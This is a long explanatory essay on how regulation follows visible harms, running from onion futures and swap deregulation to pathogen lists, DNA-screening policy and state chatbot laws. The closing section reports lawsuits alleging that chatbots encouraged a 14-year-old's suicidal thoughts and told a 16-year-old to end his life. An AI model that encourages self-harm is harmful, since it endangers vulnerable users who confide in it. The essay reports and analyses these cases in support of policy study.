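In 1955 Vincent Kosuga, an onion farmer, and Sam Siegel, a trader, cornered the onion market on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, controlling enough of the supply to move the price as they liked. After a public outcry, Gracie Pfost, a congresswoman from Idaho, introduced a bill to ban trading in onion futures, and it became law in August 1958.

The U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* forbids contracts for the future delivery of onions "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", meaning an exchange, and sets a fine of up to $5,000. A farmer and a wholesaler can still agree privately in October on a price for onions to be delivered in March. The ban therefore applies only where trading is most legible, on an exchange with published prices and a list of members.

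The ban on onion futures is also unusually narrow, covering a single vegetable. Traders have tried to corner metals too, but Congress did not ban metal futures. It singled out onions because of one scandal, not because onion futures were riskier than copper futures.

### How swaps got out of the exchange-trading rule

For most other goods, the law required futures to trade on an exchange approved by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1974 Congress extended the law from particular farm goods to almost anything on which people trade futures. This put swaps at legal risk when they appeared in the 1980s. In a typical swap, one company pays another a fixed rate of interest and receives a variable rate in return. Swaps resembled futures but did not trade on an exchange, so they would be illegal if a court decided they were futures.

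Banks wanted to be sure their contracts would be enforceable, and the government gave them that assurance in stages. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) describes those stages. In 1989 the CFTC stated that most swaps were not suitable for regulation as futures. In 1992 Congress gave the agency the power to grant exemptions, and in 1993 the agency exempted swaps that met four conditions. Both sides had to be either institutions or people who each had more than $10 million in assets. The terms could not be standardized, each side had to care whether the other could pay, and the parties could not trade on a system open to many bidders at once.

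The market soon outgrew those conditions. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, swaps had become increasingly standardized by the mid-1990s, largely because dealers used the same master agreement. They were becoming much like futures, except that they weren't traded on an exchange.

Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999, thought the agency should look at the market again. In May 1998 it published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a "concept release" that asked the public whether these contracts needed regulation and, if so, what kind. The release contained no rule. The Treasury objected at once, questioned whether the agency had jurisdiction, and offered to seek legislation. That July, in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born warned senators that the Treasury's draft bill would prevent her agency from acting.

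At the request of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress restricted the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until the end of March 1999. Born left office that year.

The legibility explanation only partly fits this episode. The swap market was hard to see into because nobody had a list of who owed what to whom. But officials knew the market existed and roughly how big it was, and one regulator tried to find out more. Other regulators stopped her, partly because they feared that even asking would make people doubt whether existing contracts were legal.

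### Why experts were supposed to need no protection

In November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC (now under Born's successor), recommended that Congress exclude most swaps between large parties from the futures law. It argued that expert parties "simply do not require the same protections" as small investors, and that most swap dealers already had a supervisor of some kind. It also argued that other markets did not rely on swaps to set their prices, and that something like an interest rate would be very hard to manipulate because the market behind it is so large.

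The group made an exception for goods with a finite supply. Harvests are seasonal, crops rot, and people had repeatedly tried to corner metals, so swaps on those goods would stay under the CFTC. There was therefore some reason to treat onions more strictly than interest rates, since futures law exists largely to prevent manipulation and the cheating of small customers, and by that test onions are more dangerous.

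The test, like any rule based only on the customer, left out a third harm. If a seller of protection fails, the buyer loses money and may then be unable to pay its own debts to firms that never dealt with the seller. An expert buyer can judge whether the seller is sound, but it has little reason to count those firms' losses, and they have no say in the contract.

The regulators had recently faced this problem. In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had brought banks together to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, because it feared that a sudden collapse would harm others. The 1999 report discussed this kind of danger and recommended that Congress legalize supervised clearinghouses for swaps, which can stop one firm's failure from spreading. But it left their use voluntary, so firms could continue to deal privately.

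The report divides the $80 trillion swap market of 1998 into contracts on interest rates (72%), currencies (26%), shares (2%) and physical goods (a fraction of 1%). It gives no separate figure for credit default swaps, which were still new. According to the report, "most" dealers were banks or affiliates of securities and futures firms. AIG's swap unit was an exception because it belonged to an insurance group.

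Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. The act followed the general approach of the 1999 report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The table compares the treatment of four contracts after the act.

| | Onion futures | Maize futures | Credit default swaps between large firms | Fire insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
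| Legal? | Not on an exchange | Yes, on an approved exchange | Yes, privately | Yes, from a licensed insurer |
| Money set aside for losses | Does not apply | A deposit, adjusted daily | Whatever the parties agreed | Reserves under state law |
| Regulator of the contract | Does not apply | CFTC | None, apart from powers against fraud | State insurance department |

Lynn Stout, a law professor, argued that the act's main effect was to make the contracts enforceable. Her *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (2009) explains that English and American courts had long refused to enforce a private bet on prices unless at least one side was hedging a risk, such as a loss on a bond it owned. Speculators could still bet, but they had to rely on each other's honesty or set up an exchange with its own rules. The act ended this doctrine for financial derivatives.

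She proposed reviving the doctrine, but that might not have stopped AIG, which sold much of its protection to investors who held the securities it covered. Courts would have treated those contracts as hedges and enforced them.

The act probably changed daily trading less than its critics suggest, because the 1993 exemption already covered most private swaps. Its main effect was to take away regulators' power to withdraw that exemption.

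### AIG

Stout puts the derivatives market at about $600 trillion by 2008. Credit default swaps, too small to list in 1998, stood at $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. These totals overstate the money at risk because they add up the sums on which the parties calculate payments. Two companies that swap interest payments on $10 million, for example, never exchange the $10 million. The seller of a credit default swap, however, can end up owing most of the sum.

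AIG's Financial Products unit, which ran much of this business from London, had sold protection on about half a trillion dollars of debt without putting up any money at the start. About $79 billion of that covered securities based on mortgages, many of them risky. AIG was an insurer, and a state would have made it hold reserves against ordinary policies. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the Commission found that the 2000 act barred state regulators from treating the swaps the same way, although they were similar to insurance.

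AIG's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, a small agency that mainly oversaw savings banks and had endorsed the 1999 report. AIG came under it as the owner of a savings bank, a category that had almost nothing to do with the risk AIG was running. The Commission concluded that AIG had deliberately picked a weak regulator.

AIG's contracts could cost it money before any default. As Dupont (2009) explains in *A Second Chance at Legal Certainty*, many of them required AIG to hand over collateral, and the unit had overlooked or underrated those clauses. A seller that must cover the whole fall in value of $79 billion of securities needs $7.9 billion in cash after a 10% fall, even if every borrower is still paying. In 2008 the securities lost value, the rating agencies cut AIG's credit rating, and its customers demanded collateral for both reasons.

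On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve approved an $85 billion emergency loan to AIG. The total help available eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015). By the end of 2012 the government had recovered more than it paid out. But nobody could promise that in 2008, and taxpayers carried a risk that AIG's customers had supposedly judged for themselves.

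McDonald and Paulson also show that swaps caused only part of AIG's losses. AIG lost more than $30 billion on them, and at least $21 billion in a separate business that lent out bonds belonging to its life insurance companies. Borrowers left cash as security, and AIG put 65% of that cash into investments that would lose value if house prices fell or mortgages defaulted. When the borrowers became nervous, they asked for their money back, $5.2 billion of it on 15 September alone. State regulators supervised those life insurers, so roughly two-fifths of the combined losses came from a part of AIG that the 2000 act had not exempted from regulation.

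### How much blame the 2000 act deserves

In January 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the act "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis. It described three ways private derivatives had made matters worse. Credit default swaps reassured people who bought mortgage securities, which kept money flowing into bad loans. They also made it possible to create securities that were only bets on other mortgage securities, so one bad loan could cause several losses. And when prices fell, nobody could tell which firms had promised what. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out how exposed others were to Lehman's derivatives contracts.

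Six of the ten commissioners supported these conclusions, and four Republican appointees dissented. Born was one of the six, as she notes in an article (2013). Her questions had helped bring about the act that the panel condemned.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, listed ten essential causes, starting with cheap credit and a housing bubble. They argued that derivatives unrelated to credit had played no meaningful part. They also argued that too little regulation could not be the main explanation, because Wachovia, a large bank with three federal supervisors, nearly failed, and so did banks in European countries with stricter rules.

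Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, dissented alone. In *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Wallison, 2011), he blamed government housing policy, which by his count had encouraged 27 million risky mortgages, half the national total. In his view, AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps and "appears to have been an outlier" (ThinkAdvisor, 2011).

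The dissenters are probably right that swaps were not the main cause of the crisis as a whole. Jean Helwege, an economist who replied to Stout in the same magazine, pointed out that Lehman, Washington Mutual and several other firms lost their money on mortgages and mortgage securities, and would have lost it even if AIG had never sold a swap. Swaps on Lehman's own debt also caused less trouble than feared. *Everything You Wanted to Know about Credit Default Swaps* reports that AIG owed only $6.2 million on them.

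Wallison's argument about AIG is much weaker. Rules against rare disasters exist because of outliers like AIG, and trouble at that one seller was enough to make the government step in. He also found no evidence that swaps had spread failure from firm to firm, but the rescue let AIG pay its customers, so nobody saw what its default would have done to them. His fellow dissenters accepted that the government had acted because AIG was a huge seller of swaps and its default might have set off a chain of failures. They also attributed AIG's collapse partly to ineffective regulation and supervision.

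Hennessey and colleagues are close to the majority on the narrower question of whether an exemption left a large risk uncovered. It is uncertain whether regulators would have used the power if they had kept it. The Commission found that they had "ample power in many arenas" and often did not use it, and the Office of Thrift Supervision already had authority over AIG as a group. The CFTC might also have failed even with full powers over swaps, though it would have had the right to ask for the figures.

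### What the Dodd-Frank rules made visible

Congress reversed much of the exemption in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* describes the main changes. Many swaps must now go through a clearinghouse, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, collects deposits from both, and calls for more as prices move. Those swaps must also trade on an exchange or a similar platform. Dealers and other firms with very large positions must meet additional capital and collateral requirements. Companies that use swaps to hedge ordinary business risks are exempt from the clearing and trading rules.

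These rules would have affected AIG well before September 2008. A clearinghouse might have refused its mortgage swaps because they were so unusual, but the capital and collateral rules for large sellers would still have applied and made the business look much less like free income. Clearing also concentrates many firms' risks in one place, as the 1999 report had recognised, so the clearinghouse must not fail.

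The reporting rule most directly addresses legibility. Firms must report every swap to a data repository, so that regulators can see who owes what to whom and the public can see prices and trading volumes. In 2008 the lack of this information made banks more afraid of one another and less willing to lend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. Holtz-Eakin (2011) thought that only a handful of derivatives had mattered and that Congress had perhaps overdone the reform, but even he agreed, in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, that moving some derivatives onto clearinghouses or exchanges was an improvement.

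The reporting required by the Dodd-Frank Act came too late for AIG. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission under Brooksley Born had asked about reporting and clearing twelve years before the act passed, and the government had rescued AIG almost two years before. The act also kept the ban on onion futures and extended it to futures on film box-office receipts, a market that had not yet opened.

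## Dangerous pathogens: rules built on lists of names and on federal funding

Congress exempted swaps on purpose, but many disease-causing microbes fall outside federal permit rules without anyone having made a similar decision. American law on dangerous pathogens mostly applies when an organism is on a government list or a laboratory takes federal research money. A private laboratory that takes no such money can keep unlisted organisms that cause serious disease without a federal permit, whereas someone sending live butterflies to another state may need one.

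### Butterflies and unlisted microbes

USDA requires a permit to import live butterflies and moths or move them between states, according to USDA APHIS's *Butterflies and Moths*. Applicants use the form for plant pests and noxious weeds, presumably because caterpillars eat plants, so butterflies come under the same kind of rule as the orange petunias. A breeder who supplies butterflies for release needs a permit for each state she sends them to, but not for each customer, according to the agency's *Butterflies and Moths FAQ's*.

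APHIS has adjusted these rules by species and place. Its *Butterfly Environmental Release Decision Chart* (2019) accepts releases of black swallowtails in Alabama but not in Arkansas, and rules out monarchs in Arizona. Painted ladies and some other common species have the code "NPR", which presumably means they need no permit. The burden is filling out a form, and officials appear to have considered risk once butterflies were in the regulated category.

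Suppose a private company with no federal grants keeps vials of HIV and tuberculosis bacteria in a rented building. Both can kill, but the company needs no federal permit to possess them. It would still need a permit to import them, OSHA's rules would protect its staff, and federal law makes it a crime to keep a pathogen for use as a weapon. State and local governments may also require licences. But none of these laws gives the federal government a list of private laboratories that keep dangerous organisms.

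### The list and the grant

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and USDA run the Federal Select Agent Program, which lists organisms and toxins that the government considers a potential "severe threat to public health and safety". Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register first, regardless of who funds the work. The list includes Ebola virus but not HIV, hepatitis viruses or malaria parasites.

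A list has advantages. Scientists can check before they start whether the rules cover their work, and an inspector can compare a laboratory's inventory with the list. A prosecutor doesn't have to persuade a jury that a particular virus is dangerous. Leaving HIV off the list is also defensible, because the program is meant for organisms that could cause a sudden disaster, and HIV spreads slowly and is treatable.

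A list covers only the organisms that somebody has already identified, judged dangerous and added. It also classifies organisms, although the danger may come from what a researcher does with one. If an experiment made an unlisted virus spread more easily, the virus would not automatically be added to it.

Federal funding fills part of this gap. The government can attach conditions to grants without a new law from Congress, and universities that depend on grants have strong reasons to comply. In 2014, the Obama administration used this power to pause certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and a 2017 framework followed (Reason, 2025). But the source of a laboratory's money has nothing to do with how dangerous its organisms are, and a company funded by sales or private investment isn't bound by these conditions.

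### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the farming town of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found laboratory equipment, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some with labels such as "HIV". The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen using a false name. *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes how officials responded.

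Harper reported the warehouse to the FBI, which told her roughly two months later that it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. The CDC came in May 2023, after the town's congressman intervened. It listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels and concluded that there was "no evidence of select agents or toxins". It did not test any of the vials, although many had coded labels or none at all and local officials offered to pay for testing.

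According to those officials, someone at the CDC later told them that the agency could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent. The city manager, Nicole Zieba, asked whether the CDC would be powerless against a terrorist who removed the label from a vial of deadly virus. The CDC official said yes and called this a known gap in the agency's authority.

The committee thought this account of the law "appears to be false". According to Newsweek, the CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism and denies that it had authority to investigate or seize samples on its own. Whoever is right, the officials at the scene applied the list only to names they could read, and a list that is clear on paper is much harder to apply to a freezer full of unmarked tubes.

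Nobody knows how dangerous the warehouse was. CDC officials wrote that most of what they could identify was not a serious threat to public health. Local officials reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola" while clearing the site, but they had no photograph of it, and the containers inside were not labelled that way. By the time the CDC replied to their question about it, they had destroyed the contents under a court order. The Reedley case therefore proves that nobody was monitoring the warehouse, but it is weak evidence that a disaster was close.

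The laboratory was closed mostly under ordinary local law, starting with the building code and ending with a court order to remove a public nuisance. Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023 on charges concerning fraud and false statements, and a court has since convicted him. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reported that by August 2026 he was seeking a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that his sentencing was delayed again in October.

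The committee's chairman said that Americans would reasonably ask how many other secret laboratories there were, and that nobody knew. The FBI believes that a laboratory found more recently in Las Vegas may be linked to Reedley, according to *Rep. Kiley Urges House Leadership to Advance Bipartisan Bill*, from the office of California congressman Kevin Kiley. Kiley was promoting a bill for stronger federal oversight of illegal laboratories.

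### Why the National Academies advised against predicting danger from genes

Lawmakers could try to define dangerous organisms by their genes instead of their names. The idea came up after a federal advisory board warned in 2006 that companies' growing ability to make DNA was weakening controls that depended on restricting access to samples. The government asked the National Academies whether software could predict from an organism's genome whether it belonged on the select agent list.

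The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) concluded that the severity of a disease could not be reliably predicted from a pathogen's genetic sequence alone, because it depends on many genes acting together and on the person or animal infected. The decision to list an organism also depends on facts outside its genome, such as whether doctors have a treatment. Under a law with criminal penalties, a false alarm could make a harmless experiment an offence, and a missed threat would look officially safe.

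The committee discussed a more modest use of sequences, in which software could compare a new sequence with those of listed organisms and their harmless relatives and decide which group it belonged to. This would draw a clearer boundary around each listed name, hence the study's subtitle, "A Brighter Line". The National Research Council paired this with a "yellow flag" system, under which certain other sequences would prompt caution without triggering the full legal rules. Neither proposal would have covered a dangerous organism unlike anything on the list.

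Prediction from sequence has improved since 2010, so the committee's answer may not hold indefinitely. But its objection that listing is partly a policy judgement would still apply even if disease could be predicted perfectly.

### The May 2025 order and the move from names to risk

A new policy for federally funded research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*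 (2025) warned that the dangerous kind could cause "widespread mortality".

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Its drafters describe it as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It prohibits federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include easier spread and resistance to vaccines or treatments. An independent board reviews less certain cases and advises the agency that would fund the work.

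No law in the earlier cases made risk itself the trigger in this way. But the policy binds only institutions that take federal money for life sciences. An institution that takes any must assess all its research in the field, including privately funded projects, and report the risky ones each year. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent and warned that ignoring the advice may hurt their chances of federal money later. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would need a new statute. The select agent rules are unchanged.

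The policy also covers mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating them, fearing that immune systems might not recognise them and that nothing in nature would keep them in check. Nobody had made such bacteria, so officials had no organism to list or inspect.

Less than two years later, a footnote in the U.S. Government's policy stated that enhancing the harmful consequences of an agent "includes creation of mirror organisms". This is a counterexample to the claim that rules reach only visible things in old categories, but a limited one, because the footnote applies only to people within reach of federal funding. The drafters also relied on naming the hazard. They probably had to, because the general wording concerns making an existing agent worse, and a mirror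 bacterium would be a new organism.

### Checks on orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA made to order. Some suppliers check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism. The industry calls this screening, though not in Huber's sense, because no authority approves the orders in advance. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to software that private companies developed in the mid-2000s for voluntary use.

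The federal government first required DNA screening in 2024, as a condition of funding, and the May 2025 order called for a stricter version. The White House issued the stricter version on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences money may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding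 for up to five years.

No American law requires the same checks on orders from everyone else. The table shows how the three sets of federal rules apply to four kinds of laboratory.

| Laboratory | Select agent rules | July 2026 research policy | November 2026 DNA policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes federal life sciences money, holds a listed organism | Must register | Binding | Binding |
| Takes federal life sciences money, holds only unlisted organisms | Do not apply | Binding | Binding |
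| Takes no federal money, holds a listed organism | Must register | Advice only | Does not apply |
| Takes no federal money, holds only unlisted organisms | Do not apply | Advice only | Does not apply |

Reedley seems to have been in the bottom row, unless the freezer label was accurate.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed to close the gap for DNA orders. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Department of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. The House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills into one law that covers every supplier, and hopes it will be enacted early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

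Companies are asking for this regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in June from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want regulation, since those that pay for checks compete with others that don't. This motive is not an argument against the law, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists as one risk that the regulated companies will capture the rules.

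Hopkins also describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that rules on who may sell into the US market could spread the checks abroad through economic incentives, without an international agreement. The November policy creates that incentive only for suppliers that want federally funded customers.

### Objections to broader triggers, and the replies

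Researchers lose the clear notice that a list gave them. Under the July policy, they must decide for themselves whether a project might have one of the seven outcomes and sign a statement of their conclusion. Writing for a federation of research societies, Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that this first responsibility falls on scientists and their institutions. If a scientist fails to recognise and report dangerous work that nobody had planned, the government may revoke her funding and bar her from more for up to five years. An institution facing that penalty may well refuse useful projects, a loss that Huber thought regulators overlook.

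The drafters tried to limit the uncertainty. They define research as having dangerous potential only if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which leaves out results that are possible but highly unlikely. They say the policy does not forbid the development of vaccines and other essential medical products, and an agency can ask for a faster review in an emergency. These limits help, but "non-trivial" is still a matter of opinion, and the deciding opinion may be one an official forms after something has gone wrong.

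Scientists may be able to forecast danger even though the National Academies found that software could not, because the tasks are different. The 2010 committee considered a computer that would classify an organism from its genes alone. A scientist planning an experiment knows what she is trying to achieve and can stop if the results surprise her. The policy relies on this, since it requires her to halt the work and report it within 24 hours.

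Workload is a more practical complaint. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes several American specialists' reactions to the DNA policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed it but expected a huge amount of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought the checks necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a natural or a deliberate pandemic.

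None of the three argued against having the DNA checks, and Esvelt regretted that they bind only federally funded researchers. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, had also told the government that it strongly supported "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" checks. Specialists therefore seem to object much less to checks on every buyer than to open-ended judgements about their experiments. A check on orders puts little burden on an honest customer and doesn't require her to predict anything.

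A rule that every laboratory must register would be harder to design. It would cover thousands of harmless school, brewery and water-testing laboratories unless lawmakers could define the dangerous ones, which would bring back the problem of the list. It also might not have exposed Reedley, because a fugitive using a false name was unlikely to register. However, the CDC noted that American laboratories had supplied many of the organisms in the warehouse. If the law had required suppliers to sell only to registered customers, a check might have caught Zhu's false name years before Harper saw the hose.

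## Consumer chatbots: state laws of 2025 and 2026

Chatbots are the obvious test of whether lawmakers regulate visible consumer AI products first. Congress was still debating chatbot bills in 2026, so the evidence comes mainly from the states.

State legislators took little interest in chatbots at first. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted 210 state bills from 2025 that affected industry. Chatbots made up 3.8% of them, or fewer than ten bills, compared with 2.9% for frontier models and 9.6% for employment. The report was written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit with members from companies, universities and civic groups, whose *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November 2026. The two counts may define chatbot bills differently, but that is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold rise.

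### Laws by subject

Counting laws is harder than counting bills because every tracker defines AI differently. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, at least states its method. It counts anything related to AI, including study committees, self-driving cars and budget items, and found 136 laws by November 2025. MultiState's year-end report, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, raised the total to 144 laws out of 1,208 bills. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) mostly count states instead of laws, so the last two columns of the table are not directly comparable.

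| Subject | New laws in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 67 | 31 states regulate political deepfakes |
| Chatbots | 5 | 12 states have companion chatbot laws by June |
| Hiring | None specifically on hiring | Colorado and Connecticut pass laws |
| Frontier models | 2 (California and New York) | Illinois becomes the third state |

Deepfakes lead by a wide margin. Their harm is highly legible, since a victim can show the picture to a legislator, and it fits existing categories such as fraud and election law. But most of these laws punish the person who makes or spreads the fake. In MultiState's November count, 110 of the 136 laws put no duty on private companies that build or use AI. Minnesota went further in 2026 and banned online services from offering tools that make nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000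 per violation.

Hiring software attracted more than twice as many bills as chatbots in 2025, yet none of the laws that MultiState lists as putting duties on companies was specifically about hiring. This fits the legibility explanation, because a rejected applicant rarely learns that software made the choice. Colorado and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that address this problem by requiring employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants. Legislators can regulate something hard to see once they know about it. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), describes a wider interest in uses of AI that people may not notice.

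Chatbots became the most active subject of state AI regulation in 2026, according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. By 1 July, he had counted more than 100 bills and 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products, out of 109 AI laws. At most 14% of the chatbot bills had passed, close to the 12% that MultiState found for all AI bills in 2025. Legislators introduced far more chatbot bills, but these were not unusually likely to pass. Other trackers give lower totals. The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, compiled by Gluck and Fryc (2026), listed 11 new laws by late August because it includes only those that explicitly define or cover chatbots.

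Brennen also counted 28 new laws on data centres, twice as many as on chatbots. Data centres are the most visible part of the AI industry, and companies train frontier models in some of them. Yet the laws he describes deal with electricity bills, water, tax breaks and building permits. A state utility commission can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but it can't tell from that what a model can do.

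A competing explanation for the rise in chatbot laws is federal politics. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but said the federal government should leave child safety and data centres to the states. Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators towards both subjects, although he expects both would have drawn attention anyway. The five chatbot laws of 2025 came before the order, so it can't have started the trend.

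### What California's law requires

The best-known early law is California's SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced its signing on 13 October 2025, along with that of other laws on children's online safety. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", and legislators have tried three ways of defining that category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). California's definition covers chatbots that can simulate a social relationship. New York's depends on how the chatbot behaves, for example whether it remembers users between sessions or starts emotional conversations. The GUARD Act, a proposed federal law, would cover chatbots that a company designed or marketed for companionship.

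Suppose a lonely teenager talks every night to a chatbot that its maker markets as a homework helper. California's definition probably covers the chatbot, unless one of the law's exemptions applies. New York's covers it if the chatbot remembers the teenager and asks personal questions. A definition based on marketing probably misses it, though the danger to the teenager is the same under all three.

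SB 243 exempts customer service bots, video game bots and voice assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that such exemptions are difficult to apply because one chatbot often does several jobs. Many bills don't make clear whether a customer service bot that also chats about a user's life still counts as one.

A company that the law does cover has several duties:

- It must tell users clearly that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human.
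- It must have a protocol for detecting, removing and responding to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which includes referring the user to a crisis service.
- It must tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours that this is so and that they should take a break, and take measures to keep sexual material from them.
- From July 2027 it must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

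People who can show that a violation injured them may sue, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. This is a real burden, but a company doesn't need a permit or pre-release testing for its chatbot. In Huber's terms, the law is much closer to standard-setting than to screening.

The magazine Governing reported that Padilla's bill, SB 243, became considerably narrower during drafting and lost supporters as a result. Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 1064, whose backers wanted strict limits on children's access to chatbots. Industry groups had lobbied on both bills. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that two of these groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, though that money also covered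 many other bills.

### How later laws differ

Oregon and Georgia both enacted chatbot laws in 2026. Oregon's SB 1546 is closer to California's SB 243 than Georgia's is. Like SB 243, it requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and it lets individuals sue. Unlike SB 243, it also restricts features that encourage dependence, such as rewarding users for long conversations.

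Georgia's SB 540 has stricter reminder rules than California's law. According to Gluck and Fryc, all users must be told every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and minors must be told every hour. A 15-year-old who talked to a chatbot from 6 to 10 p.m. would get one reminder in California and four in Georgia. Georgia also covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

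California added to its own law in September 2026, when Newsom signed child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). That spring, the Future of Privacy Forum had noted that none of the bills it was following would set such limits. Most required a company to act only after a user had expressed distress.

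Engine, which lobbies for startups, objects that a company with users in a dozen states may face a dozen sets of rules, and that makers of tutoring or translation tools could be covered too. Its most alarming example is a Tennessee law that, it says, makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. Gluck and Fryc list no such law among those enacted. If Tennessee did pass it, the law would place a very heavy burden on a category of conversation, whether or not anyone was hurt.

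### How the harm became visible

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. For months he had confided in a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to simulated characters. According to court documents reported by ABA Journal, he discussed his suicidal thoughts with the chatbot and it encouraged him. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case on undisclosed terms.

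In Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, Padilla also said that the issue had hit close to home after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents allege that ChatGPT told him to end his life. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) likewise cites families' lawsuits over suicides as background to that state's bill.

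These cases gave legislators an unusual kind of evidence, the text of the chatbot conversations, from which a lawyer can quote what the product wrote, in order. Lung cancer caused by radon, by contrast, is the same disease many other patients have, and nothing in the body shows which basement caused it. The chatbot victims could also be identified, their parents were ready to speak for them, and there was a company to sue.

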